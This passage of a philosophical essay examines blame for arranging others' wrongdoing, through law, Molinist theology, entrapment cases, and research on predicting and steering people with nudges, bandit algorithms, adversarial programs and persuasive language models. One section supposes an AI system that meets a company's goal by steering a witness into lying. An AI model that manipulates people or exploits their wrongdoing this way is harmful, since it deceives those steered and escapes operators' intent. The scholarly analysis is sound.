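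The principle is harder to apply when the first person has made the second one desperate. In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain, and he later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that his choice and his doctors' acts broke the chain between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal disagreed, in a decision that academic critics think is inconsistent with *Kennedy*. Whichever court was right, an arranger who leaves someone with no bearable alternative can't escape blame by claiming that the person chose freely.

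Even where the principle applies, it determines only whose act the lie is. Farquhar committed no crime by drinking, so nobody could have been his accomplice. When the second person's act is a crime, the law can treat someone who helped or encouraged it as a party to the crime. Williams thought this was the right way to assign responsibility in such cases, and the legal scholar A. P. Simester agrees.

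### Expecting a wrong and needing one

The second question is about intention. According to the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to intend it. The act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must not be the aim or a means to it, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, a pilot can be permitted to bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but not to bomb civilians to terrify their government, because that uses their deaths as a means.

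Suppose the head of an inquiry questions Anna in public because the public has a right to hear her, though he expects her to lie. A schemer who wants a cover-up arranges the same hearing because she will lie. The two would act differently if they learned that Anna would be honest in public. The head of the inquiry would be relieved and go ahead, while the schemer would call off the hearing. An arranger whose plan needs the wrong act therefore does more than foresee it.

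The schemer might deny intending that Anna do *wrong*, since the plan required only that the inquiry believe something false, and an honest mistake by her would have worked equally well. This resembles Báñez's claim that God moves a sinner to the action but not to what makes it sinful. The distinction is real, but it is a weak excuse here, because the schemer was counting on Anna to deceive the inquiry deliberately and had no reason to expect an honest mistake. Someone who sets a trap in order to prosecute the person who falls into it cannot use this excuse at all, because an innocent act would leave nothing to prosecute.

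Many people see a moral difference between means and side effects, but this may not show that they accept the doctrine. Cushman and Young (2011) proposed that such distinctions affect our moral judgements indirectly, by changing what we think someone caused or intended. If so, people may agree about the two pilots because of how they ordinarily judge cause and intention, and their agreement gives the doctrine little independent support.

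Molinists usually say that God permits sin but does not cause it. *Molinism's kryptonite* (Rusavuk 2024) describes the view as holding that God controls everything but does not directly cause everything. Leaving aside God's general cooperation with every act, this fits Hart and Honoré's principle well, but it fits double effect less well. If God put Judas where he would betray Jesus because the plan of salvation required a betrayal, God was relying on the betrayal. A Molinist can reply that God needed only the death of Jesus and accepted the treachery as part of the best available history. This reply is more convincing for sins that contribute nothing to God's plan than for a sin the plan depends on.

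### Whether Molinism is as bad as Calvinism

"Permits" also suggests someone who stands by, whereas the Molinist God creates both the person and the situation. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Walls asked whether this makes Molinism as bad as Calvinism. In Calvinism, God determines who will be saved, and critics object that a good God would save everyone. Molina's God cannot simply decide that someone will freely accept grace. But if some people who are lost would have accepted it in other circumstances, God knew this and put them where they would refuse.

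A Molinist can say that people who refuse grace were able to accept it in their actual circumstances. That supports blaming them for refusing, but it does not explain why God chose those circumstances. A better defence is that God could not have put them in circumstances where they would have accepted, but this is true only of people who would have refused in any circumstances. Even then, the Molinist has to explain why God makes them face the choice at all.

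Craig has suggested that perhaps everyone who is lost would have been lost in any circumstances. This would answer Walls, but it is hard to believe that circumstances affect many human choices yet never affect whether someone accepts or refuses grace. Walls prefers to say that God gives everyone the form of grace most likely to win their free consent, if necessary after death. This is kinder, but it greatly restricts God's freedom to use one person's refusal for the benefit of others.

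God's reason for arranging the circumstances of a sin does not excuse the sinner. Judas did not betray Jesus in order to save humanity, so the fact that God had that aim does not excuse him. Judas's guilt also does not justify God's decision to put him in those circumstances.

### Luck in the choices God is given

A God who does the best that the true counterfactuals allow may still owe a good result partly to luck. Thomas Nagel used the term "circumstantial luck" for cases where factors outside our control decide which moral tests we face. A man who became a guard in a Nazi camp might have lived blamelessly if his family had moved to Argentina when he was a baby. Rusavuk argues that the Molinist God is subject to luck of this kind:

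1. God does not control which counterfactuals of freedom are true, so God's options depend on circumstantial luck.
2. The amount of good that God brings about therefore varies from one possible world to another.
3. If the good God brings about varies, so does the praise God deserves.
4. So the praise God deserves varies with something outside God's control.

This is awkward for theists who hold that no possible being could deserve more praise than God. Steven Cowan distinguishes two ways God might plan. God might form an ideal plan and then check whether it is feasible, but it would be extraordinarily lucky if the plan turned out to be feasible. Most Molinists think God instead looks at the feasible worlds first and then forms a plan. Cowan and Rusavuk reply that it is still lucky that any feasible world is good enough, since every possible person might have been like an Anna who would lie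 wherever God placed her.

A Molinist may answer that God always deserves as much praise as the true counterfactuals allow. Rusavuk replies that if somebody performed only three brave acts in every possible world, we would not call him maximally courageous just because nobody else did better. This is a fair point about very bad lists of counterfactuals, but the third step is more doubtful. Rusavuk supports it with a lottery winner who gives a tenth to charity and seems to deserve more praise if the prize is a billion dollars than if it is a thousand. Yet in the Gospels Jesus values a poor widow's two small coins above the larger gifts of the rich. Someone who thinks praise depends on what people do with what they have can reject this step, but must then deny that this kind of luck affects how much praise anyone deserves. Rusavuk claims only that the argument makes Molinism harder to accept,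 not that it shows Molinism to be false.

The argument concerns praise rather than blame because Molinists hold that God cannot do wrong. Other arrangers can, and may deserve blame for it. David Lewis described cases of moral luck in which two people would both do wrong if tempted, but only the unlucky one is tempted. When someone arranges the circumstances, that person, rather than luck, determines who is tempted, and so owes a reason for the choice.

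### Trapping the innocent and the guilty

Courts face a practical version of these questions when the police tempt someone into crime. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informer said he was suffering and repeatedly asked Sherman to find him drugs. Sherman avoided the request at first but then gave in. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, distinguishing a trap for the "unwary innocent" from one for the "unwary criminal". In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents posing as various organisations wrote to a Nebraska farmer for more than two years before he ordered illegal pornography. The Court overturned his conviction too, because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him.

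Under this test, the court must decide what the defendant would have done if the government had left him alone. This is a counterfactual of freedom, which a jury has to judge from evidence such as the defendant's record and how readily he agreed. Some courts and scholars prefer an objective test, which depends on whether the temptation was strong enough to draw in a normally law-abiding person. An arranger with middle knowledge could defeat the purpose of both tests by finding the one mild temptation that would work on a particular person who would resist almost every other.

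Entrapment law is a poor guide to how much blame the person trapped deserves. In the United States the defence normally applies only when the government or someone working for it provides the temptation. Sherman would have had no entrapment defence if a private enemy had pestered him in the same way, though he would have been no more blameworthy. In England entrapment is not a defence, but a court can stop the prosecution as an abuse of process. These rules make more sense as limits on what a state may do before it punishes someone than as a measure of that person's guilt.

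### How an arranger's intention changes blame

Ordinary people seem to blame a wrongdoer less when somebody else planned the wrong. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, gave 78 people a story about a government that destroys food and farm machinery, causing a shortage. Hungry workers then raid a village and kill people. In one version the government causes the shortage to provoke the raid, and in the other it causes the shortage by accident. The workers know of no plan in either version. Participants rated how far they agreed that each party should be blamed.

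In every version of the story used in a second study, with 334 people, the government planned a raid on a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. A later study, with 300 people and four stories, again compared deliberate with accidental arrangements.

| Study and version | Blame for the person who acts | Blame for the arranger |
|---|---|---|
| First study, accidental shortage | 5.32 | 5.05 |
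| First study, deliberate shortage | 4.35 | 6.27 |
| Second study, a different village | 4.27 | 6.01 |
| Second study, the planned village | 3.89 | 6.05 |
| Later study, accidental | 5.15 | not compared |
| Later study, deliberate | 4.20 | not compared |

In the second study, people blamed the workers less when they attacked the planned village, but blamed the government almost the same amount in both versions, so blame did not simply move from one party to the other. In the later study, people agreed more strongly that the arranger had *made* the other person act when the arrangement was deliberate (5.27) than when it was accidental (3.51), but they did not think that the situation itself was a stronger cause. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the wrongdoer as controlled from a distance when the act matches somebody's plan.

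The effect of an exact match was small, and in the accidental version of the first story the government also did not know what would happen, so that comparison does not isolate intention. Murray and Lombrozo also found only a small difference when they compared manipulators who intended a death with those who merely foresaw it. The plan must also be aimed at the other person's act. Phillips and Shaw contrast their results with an earlier study by Lagnado and Channon, in which a wife poisons her husband and an ambulance centre then ignores her call. People did not blame the centre less when she had poisoned him deliberately, perhaps because she had not planned for it to ignore the call.

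These experiments do not show that people are *right* to blame the workers less. The workers faced the same hunger, knew the same facts and had the same alternatives in both versions of the first story. Their hunger is a good reason to blame them less, but it applies equally when the shortage was an accident. As with Diana's plan for Ernie, another person's purpose seems to be no excuse if it changes nothing about the choice itself. If so, Anna deserves as much blame for her lie as she would if the inquiry had chosen the public setting by chance.

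### When the arranger is a machine

In all these cases, the arranger is God, a person or a group of people. If a machine chooses Anna's setting, the company that built it and the operator using it may share the blame. The discussion below extends the arguments above to that case and does not describe existing law.

Suppose first that the operator tells the machine to get Anna to lie. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes a decider, who sets a goal, from an implementer, who works out when, where and how to achieve it. It suggests that people hold human implementers partly responsible because implementers know what they are trying to bring about and directly cause it. Here the machine does the implementer's planning, but unless it is a responsible agent, its choice of setting is not a free act that could relieve the operator of blame. Anna still lies freely,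 but the operator is to blame for setting out to get her to lie.

Blame is harder to assign if the operator asks only that the company come through the inquiry with as little damage as possible, and the machine calculates that this requires Anna to lie. No human intended the lie, although the plan depended on it. If engineers have kept the program and its inputs, they can run it again with the prediction changed to say that Anna would be honest in public. If it then chooses a different setting, it chose the first one because it predicted she would lie there. With a human schemer, we usually have to rely on testimony to establish this. The operator was careless to set a goal that other people's wrongdoing could serve and not check how the machine would pursue it. An operator who learns what the machine is doing and lets it continue is no longer merely careless.

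Like Kennedy, the machine's makers supply something that another adult chooses to use. An operator who understands the system may therefore take on much of the responsibility. But if the makers know that the system tends to get results through other people's misconduct and hide this, the operator's choice is not fully informed. Makers who keep running and updating the system are also more involved than Kennedy was after he handed over the syringe. Adding makers and operators need not reduce the blame any one of them deserves, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them.

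Scale creates a problem for Hart and Honoré's principle, which deals with one act at a time. Suppose an operator lets the machine place a thousand people where each will probably lie, as in the earlier example. Each lie is the free act of the person who tells it, so on this principle the operator caused none of them. Yet the operator could be almost certain that most of these people would lie, and could have chosen settings that led to far fewer lies. Blaming the operator for choosing that policy makes more sense than looking for a separate causal link to each lie. We already judge some employers this way. If a bank sets sales targets that its staff can meet only by cheating customers, each clerk who cheats is to blame, and so are the managers who set the targets.

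## How well machines can predict what a person would do

An operator who places a thousand people in settings where each will probably tell a lie relies on a machine's estimate of what each person would do there. Choosing those settings well requires such an estimate for every setting the machine could bring about. Molina's God knows what each person would do in all of them, but a machine has to infer this from what people have done, and each person makes any particular choice in only one setting.

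### What an experiment leaves open

Statisticians describe this difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Suppose an app can remind people to report some extra income to the tax office. For each person, let Y(1) be 1 if they would report it with the reminder and 0 if they would not, and define Y(0) the same way for what they would do without the reminder. The reminder's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). If the app reminds Ben, we can observe his Y(1) but never his Y(0). Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The earlier table of what Anna and Ben would do in private and in public lists potential outcomes, and no data could fill in both entries for the same person on the same occasion.

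An experiment helps with groups. If the app reminds a random half of its users, the two halves should be alike in other respects. Say that 60% of people report the income with the reminder and 50% without it. It is tempting to conclude that the reminder changed what 10% of people did, but very different populations would produce the same two figures:

| What the person would do | Reminder backfires on nobody | Reminder backfires on as many as possible |
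|---|---|---|
| Report the income either way | 50% | 10% |
| Report it only with the reminder | 10% | 50% |
| Report it only without the reminder | 0% | 40% |
| Hide it either way | 40% | 0% |

So the share of people whom the reminder changes for the better could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. In general, if a proportion *p* act well with a prompt and *q* without it, this share is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*. Kallus proves that even infinite data would not reveal the exact share, unless people with the same recorded characteristics all act alike under at least one of the two options.

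Knowing more about people narrows this range. Suppose half the users are forgetful and the other half resent being told what to do. The reminder raises honest reporting from 20% to 90% in the first group and lowers it from 80% to 30% in the second. The overall rates are still 60% with the reminder and 50% without it, but now the share of users who report the income only because of the reminder must be between 35% and 50%. The app can also remind only the forgetful users, which gets 85% of all users to report the income.

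Repeated observation can make the estimate specific to one person. If Ben makes the same sort of choice every day, the app can remind him on randomly chosen days and compare what he does on days with and without a reminder. This works if he stays much the same and one day's reminder does not affect the next. It does not work for a choice he makes only once. Like the thousand replays of Alice's choice, it gives only the odds of what he would do, not what he would do next Tuesday.

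Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a decision-maker needs only the chance of each outcome under each option. If 49% of patients like this one recover with a treatment and 21% without it, the doctor should treat, and no other rule based on the same information would save more patients. They also doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened under the other option unless the world is deterministic, which is close to the grounding objection. They are criticising Judea Pearl and his collaborators, who think we should care who would benefit from a treatment and whom it would harm.

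Dawid and Senn are right about an arranger who wants only a high total, so it doesn't need the certain knowledge that Molina attributed to God. But anyone judging the arranger may want to know what Pearl wants to know. The app's records would look the same in both columns of the table, even though the reminder makes nobody behave worse in the first column and turns 40% of people from honesty to concealment in the second.

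### Forecasting lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), is the best-known test of how well data predict individual lives. It gave 160 teams data on thousands of American children from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For school grades, the top score was an R² of 0.19, where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

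Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They distinguish learning error from irreducible error. Learning error comes from misjudging the average result for people with a given record, and better algorithms can reduce it. Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical. A boy they call Charles had a grade average of 1.75 when the model predicted 3.15, because that term he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. The researchers could not have foreseen this from any data they could have collected by the time he was nine.

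Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the best model's R² was 0.01 higher than that of a model with a single variable. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, and whether the child's parents were married to each other. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, so newer ones might do better.

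A Dutch competition did include newer methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). The best model using survey answers identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked had one. The best model using government records, trained on about four million people, identified 64%, but only 55% of its picks were right. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than older techniques on the same records. On a score that combines these two measures, where 1 is perfect, the best survey model reached 0.76, and a model using only whether and when people intended to have children reached 0.64. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the biology of conception and pregnancy, and estimated that because of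 chance, even an ideal survey model could identify at most 83% to 99% of the births.

The predictions in these studies were harder than those most arrangers need to make. An app that sends Ben a reminder only has to predict what he will do in the next few minutes, not the next six years, so a death in the family or a move to the basement is much less likely to upset the forecast. But the studies are evidence against the idea that a machine could plan a whole life from childhood, as the machine that shaped Anna's values was supposed to do.

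### Simulating particular people

Another approach is to ask a language model to answer as a particular person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the main result in 2024 was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

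Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added each person's answers to other survey questions. The simulations now choose the right answer 72.8% of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the relative score is about 92%. But picking the most common answer for everybody is right 59.3% of the time, which already gives a relative score of 75%. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

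The simulations are much worse at the predictions an arranger most needs. In economic games played for real money, they predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. They also exaggerated the effects of changing people's situations. In five experiments that compared two versions of a situation, the typical simulated effect was about five times the real one. The simulations did rank the five effects in nearly the right order, so an arranger could use them to guess which change would matter most, but not how much it would matter.

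Other attempts to build "digital twins" of individuals show the same gap between opinions and reactions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes 2,058 Americans who answered hundreds of questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), twins built from such answers are right 71.7% of the time but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested. A model can also have a low average error without capturing what is distinctive about a person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that many models asked to infer someone's personality from their writing give answers close to what is typical of people in general.

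### Centaur and its critics

Centaur comes closest to a general predictor of choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training an existing language model, Llama, on more than ten million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. When tested on people who were not in its training data, it predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. It gave the choice a person actually made a typical probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models (average negative log probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56). Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added an option, or gave people logic problems, a type of task absent from its training data.

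Critics doubt that Centaur understands the situations it is given. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur got worse, but still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding suspect that it uses patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur offers no mechanism and so models behaviour without cognition. That objection matters to psychologists, but less to an arranger, who can use a forecast without knowing why it works. Liu and Ding's result matters more to an arranger, who works by changing the situation, because a model that relies on a person's past answers may stop predicting well when the situation changes.

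Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also found that Centaur was good at predicting a person's next choice when given all their real choices so far, but poor at producing a realistic sequence by itself. In one task, two options pay off at different rates, and the rates swap halfway through. People notice and switch, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the option that no longer paid. Simply predicting that people will repeat their last choice scores well in this task, because it fails only around the switch. But someone planning fifty choices ahead has to predict the last one without knowing the first forty-nine.

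Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a larger collection, covering 208,021 people. Centaur, which was trained differently from ordinary assistants, still improved on its base model in tasks it had never seen. Giving various language models the participants' age, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores hardly changed the predictions for individuals. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it slightly worse at predicting people, and this loss was larger in newer models. So the assistants most people use are not the best predictors that current methods can produce.

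### Long chains of predictions

A plan that depends on many choices needs far better forecasts than these, because small uncertainties add up for a machine as they would for a God who knew only probabilities. If errors are independent, the chances of a perfect run are:

| Accuracy per choice | Ten right in a row | A hundred right in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 4% | Less than one in a trillion |
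| 90% | 35% | About one in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. If a machine is always right about 99 people in a hundred and always wrong about the other one, it has a 99% chance of correctly predicting all of a hundred choices by one randomly chosen person. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every hundred choices, it has no chance of predicting them all. One error can also lead to others, because a wrong prediction may result in a situation the plan did not allow for.

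### Chaos and the physics of brains

Better models and more data would help machines predict each choice more accurately, but physics may limit how far this can go. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, gives the example of weather, where detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. Single neurons and small networks of them can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable even for a superintelligence, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. They admit that nobody knows how far chaos in neurons affects what people do.

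Even when chaos rules out an exact prediction, it is often possible to give reliable odds. Meteorologists can say that there is a 30% chance of rain and be right about how often it rains on such days. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson considers a deeper kind of unpredictability, which he calls Knightian, a term from economics, in which an outsider could not reliably give even the odds. He asks whether quantum mechanics, which forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, prevents anyone from scanning a living brain well enough to predict it. He regards this as a scientific question that evidence could one day settle. If quantum mechanics does prevent this, no machine could give reliable odds for everything a person does. But Centaur and the simulated interviewees already give useful odds for many choices without brain scans, and an arranger could go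 on using those.

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that a superintelligence would not need long-range forecasts. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, an error that doubles every day is about a billion times larger after 30 days, but it never more than doubles if somebody corrects it back to its original size each day. Correction also makes long plans more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and the arranger can notice any failure and retry that step once with the same independent chance. Each step then succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the whole plan's chance of success rises from 37% to 99%.

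This method depends on continued contact. One reader noted that if a person's mind is chaotic enough to need constant correction, a retreat in the countryside might free them from the machine's influence. The arranger must also see what the person did and get another chance to act. A shopping app can do both many times a day. Someone who needs Anna to lie at a single hearing may have only one attempt, so the accuracy of the first prediction matters as much as it would without this method.

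## Personalised choice architecture: how it steers people and how strongly

Much commercial software already works by correction, observing how someone reacts and then trying again. It mostly adjusts choice architecture, the design of the setting in which people choose, including the order of options, their wording, their timing and what happens if the person does nothing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a piece of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. In one of their examples, a cafeteria puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake so that more customers take fruit.

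In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2016) uses the title term for choice architecture that an algorithm tailors to one person and keeps adjusting in response to what that person does. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route to each driver, and if she ignores it, calculates another from her new position and the current traffic. A speed hump, by contrast, slows every vehicle, including ambulances. A hypernudging algorithm can also learn from everyone else's behaviour, and one company can run it on millions of people at once. Yeung calls the technique extremely powerful, but she infers this from how it works, not from measurements of its effects.

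### The loop, one message at a time

Suppose Ben earns a little extra money most days, and an app sends him one message each evening to get him to record it. The app can send a plain reminder or a message saying that most people like him have already recorded theirs. Choosing between them is what computer scientists call a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to find out which pays best without wasting too much money on the others.

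Each evening the app takes in the context, such as whether it is a weekday and what Ben has done before, and estimates each message's chance of success in that context. It sends one message, usually the one with the higher estimate, and receives a reward of 1 if Ben records the income and 0 if he doesn't. Then it updates its estimate for that message only, since it has no data on what he would have done if it had sent the other one. In symbols, the app estimates r(*x*, *a*), the average reward from option *a* (here, a message) in context *x*.

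If it always did so, it might never discover that a message with a poor early record was in fact the better one. So it has to divide its evenings between exploiting, which means using the option that looks best, and exploring, which means trying an option to learn more about it. A simple rule is to exploit nine times out of ten and otherwise choose at random. Two weekday evenings might go like this:

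| | Plain reminder | "Most people have" message |
|---|---|---|
| Record before Monday | Worked 6 times out of 10 (60%) | Worked 1 time out of 2 (50%) |
| After Monday, when the app explores by sending the second message and Ben records his income | 6 out of 10 (60%) | 2 out of 3 (67%) |
| After Tuesday, when the app exploits by sending it again and Ben ignores it | 6 out of 10 (60%) | 2 out of 4 (50%) |

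On Wednesday the plain reminder is ahead again. The second estimate moves so much because it is based on very few tries. Better rules make the app explore more where its estimates are least certain, and an app with many users can start with what worked on people like Ben.

The app needs only these chances of success, as Dawid and Senn argued, but the operator decides what counts as success. A driver using Google Maps has at least chosen her own destination, whereas Ben may not know what result his app is designed to produce.

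How much an arranger gains by treating people differently depends on how differently they respond. In the earlier example of forgetful and resentful users, reminding only the forgetful ones raised honest reporting from 60% to 85%, so personalisation was worth 25 points. In general, if E stands for the average over all the people and situations the app deals with, the gain is

E[max r(*x*, *a*)] − max E[r(*x*, *a*)],

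where "max" picks the best option. The first term chooses the best option separately for each context, and the other chooses a single option for everybody. If the same message works best on everyone, the gain is zero, however much the app knows about each person.

### How strong ordinary nudges are

Researchers have measured ordinary nudges far more often than adaptive ones. In the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens (2022) combined 447 measured effects from many studies and found that nudged and un-nudged groups differed by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43). The average nudged person therefore scored higher than about 67% of people who were not nudged.

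But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the published average too high. Mertens reported a moderate bias of this kind. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for it and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Their estimate was *d* = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. At *d* = 0.04, the average nudged person would score higher than about 52% of people who weren't nudged.

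The corrected figure is also uncertain. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) warns that such corrections go wrong if they assume the wrong amount of bias, and that nudge studies differ so much in their methods and subjects that their results are hard to average. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised meta-analysis in general, using Mertens's study as a typical example. Some kinds of nudge may well work much better than average, most likely defaults, which take effect when people do nothing.

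Government trials are better evidence because researchers can obtain all of them, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

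An effect of 1.4 percentage points is useful to a government, since a letter to a million people would get 14,000 more of them to act. But it gives the government little control over any one person. If the letter backfires on nobody, it changes the behaviour of about one recipient in 70. However, a small average can hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did with the forgetful and resentful users, so the government trials do not rule out strong personalised steering. Researchers have to test such steering directly to find out how strong it can be.

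*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, finds that people are about equally susceptible to a nudge whether or not they know about it, and whether they deliberate or choose automatically. They are more susceptible if they already wanted the option it promotes. An arranger's nudges will therefore work best on people who need little steering, and will be least useful on someone like Anna if she firmly intends to tell the truth.

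### Steering players in simple games

A contextual bandit treats each evening as a separate problem. A more capable arranger would plan several steps ahead, accepting a worse result now for a better one later. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built programs that do this and tested them on people.

In their main game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice, the player sees a smiling face for winning a cent or a sad face for winning nothing. Before each choice, the program decides which squares will pay if chosen. It is meant to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it must give each square exactly 25 winning rounds, so it cannot simply assign more of them to the target.

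Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict players' choices, using data from 484 people who had played without this program. They then trained the program against the network by reinforcement learning, which tries different strategies and keeps those that earn the most reward. They used the network because training against people would have taken far too long. Finally, 157 new people played against the program. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

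In simulated games, the program usually begins with a run of wins on the target. Once the player has settled there, it puts wins on the target only occasionally, saving the rest for later, and assigns the other square's wins to rounds in which the player is unlikely to choose that square. If the player strays, it briefly puts wins on the target more often. When a player tries the other square, wins nothing and goes straight back to the target, the program puts a win on the other square in the round when they return. Both squares have the same number of wins, but the player sees few of those on the other square.

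This program is almost a pure arranger, but it depends on a good model of the kind of chooser it faces. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version against a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of people. When they tested it on the model of people, it steered only 58% of choices to the target, compared with 76% for the version trained for people.

They tried two other games. In one, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. A program raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds by changing only the timing of the rare symbols. It did not observe the individual player's responses, so no personalisation was involved. In the other game, a player invested money with a partner over ten rounds. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. When a program trained to earn as much as possible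 played the partner, it returned a lot at first, then sharply reduced its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. A program trained to equalise the player's and partner's total earnings used the same method to get a fairer result.

A later competition, with 3,521 players, used the two-square game to see who could steer people best. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the entry that got the most choices onto the target. They designed it by hand around the idea that people like regularity. As long as a player keeps choosing the target, wins come at regular, slowly lengthening intervals. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops until they return to the target. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. This cost them money, because those who divided their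 choices fairly evenly won 28 cents on average, while the others won 24.6.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who launched the competition, nevertheless concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way of shaping behaviour. The two reports may rely on different comparisons, since the competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules and for schedules that reacted to the player. Otherwise, they are hard to reconcile.

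The hand-made algorithm did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' program, which suggests that a good general idea about people can steer them as well as a learned model can. Reacting to the individual seems to add only a little. The two versions of the hand-made algorithm beat a fixed schedule, which ignored what the player did, by between 2 and 8 points. This comparison is rough because the schedules differed in other ways too.

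A preference of 70% is a large effect by the standards of nudge research (*d* = 1.16 for the hand-made algorithm). But the players' only information was the wins and losses that the program selected for them, they had no reason to prefer either square, and each choice was worth a cent. The program also had 100 rounds to influence them. An arranger that needs Anna to lie at a single hearing has none of these advantages, and would have to rely on what it had learned from her other choices or from other people.

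### Persuasion by language models

A chatbot can also try to change what someone thinks about the options, and it can respond to whatever they say. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them.

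To measure what personalisation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest method, the model saw the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. More elaborate methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and party, either to train the model or to train a second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies. On average across the methods, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

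Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Choosing among draft replies added a similar amount for openly available models, even without information about the person. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models were more persuasive when they made a larger number of checkable claims, though the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims.

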